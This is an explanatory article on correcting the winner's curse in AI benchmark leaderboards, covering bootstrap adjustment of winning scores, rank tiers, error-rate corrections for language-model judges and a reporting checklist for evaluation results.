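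They tested the methods on neighbourhoods in the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States. In each zone, they selected the neighbourhoods where children from poorer families seemed likely to have the highest incomes as adults.

| Method | Average estimated gain, in income percentiles | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

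In simulations based on these data, intervals from shrinkage with an assumed normal distribution contained the true value anywhere from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the zone. They did worse where the normal distribution fitted badly.

A correction can also show that the winner's curse alone does not explain why a winner later fails. JOBSTART, a US job-training programme, was tried at 13 sites, and only the one in San Jose clearly raised earnings, by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government copied the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, earnings fell by $1,135, a drop within the margin of error. Andrews and colleagues found that correcting the San Jose result for selection hardly changed it, so differences between the sites or the programmes probably played a part in the failure.

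According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the hybrid method needs normal errors whose sizes and correlations are known or can be estimated, and it never quite returns to the ordinary interval when the winner is obvious. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals by deliberately adding a little randomness to the selection. They list top-ranked models on leaderboards as one use of their method.

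### Resampling the benchmark

If the results of every model on every task are available, researchers can estimate the inflation by rerunning the contest on random selections of the tasks. Xu and colleagues do this with the m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, not the number of candidates, and m is the smaller number of tasks drawn for each rerun. By default, m is N to the power 0.9, or 268 for 500 tasks.

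1. Draw m tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each one.
2. Score all the models on these tasks and rank them again.
3. Take the model that now ranks first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), and subtract the result from the winning score.

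The third step measures how much a model gains from being chosen on a lucky set of tasks. The last step scales that gain down, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier and the gain is therefore larger than on the full benchmark. With 268 of 500 tasks, the multiplier is 0.73.

Drawing all 500 tasks in each rerun would understate the inflation. The gaps between models on the benchmark are partly luck, but resampling treats them as real, so the lucky leader would win too many of the reruns. Smaller draws add enough noise for closely matched models to swap ranks.

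Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The adjustment to the winning score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Winning score | Adjusted score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
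| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The largest adjustments are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points, and reducing it to 0.5 would take about 2,500 tasks. Its two leaders in the table are tied, so each gets the average of the adjustments for first and second place, which is 0.9 points.

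The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The median gain was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. This is a reason to be cautious about small records, but it doesn't show that seven of them were false. The inflation estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard. Each old record was also inflated, so some of the luck cancels when one record is compared with the next.

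### Tiers instead of ranks

The same reruns show how stable each model's rank is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the reruns, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each model a range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its reruns. For both leaders, that range is first to sixth. They then work down the list and put models in the same tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. This puts 13 models in the top tier.

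Models in the same tier may not be equally good, but the benchmark can't determine their order. The size of the tier depends on the rule used to form it. With ranges that cover 95% of the reruns, the top tier grows to 24 models. If results on tasks from the same software project are assumed to be correlated, it shrinks to four, although the adjustment for first place barely changes. A tier should therefore always be reported with the rule that produced it.

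### How well the bootstrap works

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, adjusted the scores, and compared them with the same models' scores on the other half. The adjustment reduced the winner's average error across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. On the LiveBench instruction-following test, where each half had only 25 tasks, 3.2 points of error remained.

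In the simulated version of SWE-bench Verified, the method cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single winning score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because each benchmark still has its own random error, which no reanalysis of the same tasks can remove.

The bootstrap can also correct too much. In another simulation, two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% answered 500 questions. The better one almost always won, so the real inflation was only 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. A smaller m made the overcorrection worse. There is no theory for choosing the best m for a given benchmark. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment ranges from 1.12 points with the default m to 1.91 with the smallest m the researchers tried there.

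Berman and colleagues compared many corrections in simulated experiments, mostly with two options, and found that none was best everywhere. When one option was much better, the uncorrected score did best. When the two were similar, the best method was to choose on one half of the data, measure on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. For gaps in between, resampling often had the smallest typical error. They also warn that corrections make an estimate noisier, which can hide a new version's real improvement over the current one.

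### What the bootstrap leaves out

The method assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the kind of task that matters, and that the list of models is fixed. Its proof also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal quality with clear gaps between the groups, which Xu and colleagues call an idealisation.

The bootstrap can rerun the contest only among published models, so its largest omission is the variants that were never published. If a laboratory tests ten equally good variants on SWE-bench Verified and submits the best, its score is on average up to about 2.8 points too high before it reaches the leaderboard. The laboratory itself can correct this by including all ten variants in the calculation.

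The method also doesn't correct for models that saw the test answers in training or for developers who used earlier scores to design new entries. It uses one set of recorded answers and verdicts, so it doesn't account for how much a score would change if the models answered again or a language-model judge graded again. If the judge overrates a certain style, the corrected score will still include that bias.

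### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

Errors in a judge's verdicts need a separate correction. With τ and f again as the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, and p as the share of answers that are really correct, its pass rate is τp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (pass rate − f) / (τ − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. To estimate τ and f, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also marked.

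Suppose τ is 0.9 and f is 0.3. A model whose answers pass 72% of the time is really correct (0.72 − 0.3)/0.6, or 70%, of the time. The same judge is much further off for weaker models and too harsh on the best ones:

| Really correct | Judge's pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| 70% | 72% | +2 points |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

A real difference of 20 points between two models therefore shows up as only 12.

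The correction makes the result less precise, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges the random error and because τ and f are estimates. If the judge marks 1,000 answers and people label 200 other answers, 100 correct and 100 wrong, the corrected score of 70% has a standard error of 4.8 points. Ignoring the judge and having people label 200 randomly chosen answers would give a standard error of 3.2 points. With a judge this inaccurate, the correction is worth using only if it draws on many labels.

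Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that takes the judge's pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's scores exceeded the human labels in the sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both samples are large. In this example, its standard error is also about 3.2 points, and giving the judge less weight reduces it to 2.7.

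But Lee and colleagues point out that such methods can be biased if the labelled answers differ from those being scored. Suppose the labelled answers come from a model that is right 70% of the time, and the judge overstates its score by 2 points. If a second model is right 90% of the time and the judge passes 84% of its answers, subtracting 2 points gives 82%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 90%, as long as τ and f are the same for both models.

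Neither correction removes selection bias. Suppose a team tests ten variants on 1,000 questions each, and every variant is right 70% of the time. Their pass rates average 72%, but with independent errors the luckiest variant reaches about 74.2%. The formula converts that to 73.6%, so 2.2 points of luck become 3.6. The team should subtract the inflation due to luck from the pass rate before correcting for the judge.

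Selection can also change the error rates, because a candidate may win by giving wrong answers that the judge tends to accept. If the winner's wrong answers pass 40% of the time instead of 30%, its pass rate is 75%, and the formula with the usual f gives 75% instead of the correct 70%. People should therefore label some of the winner's own answers. This matters even more in best-of-N sampling, where the judge has picked every answer the system returns.

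### A reporting checklist

The example in the table is an imaginary team that chose one of 12 checkpoints.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | Every candidate that could have won, including abandoned runs | 12 checkpoints from two training runs |
| Selection rule | What was scored, on what material, and when the search stopped | Highest accuracy on 500 questions, with the number of checkpoints fixed in advance |
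| Judge audit | How the judge compared with trusted labels on similar candidates | Experts checked 200 of the winner's marked answers and disagreed with 2 |
| Held-out or corrected score | A score on fresh material or, failing that, a corrected score and the method used | 79.0% on 400 new questions, after 81.4% in the selection |
| Interval | The range, and which sources of error it covers | 75.0% to 83.0%, covering the choice of questions only |
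| Tier | Which candidates the test can't separate, and by what rule | Top tier of five checkpoints, using 80% rank ranges |

If the number of candidates is unknown, as it usually is for someone else's model, the report should state this, because readers might otherwise assume there was only one. The corrected score should appear beside the raw one, so readers can see the size of the correction. Publishing each candidate's result on each question lets others repeat the correction with different assumptions.
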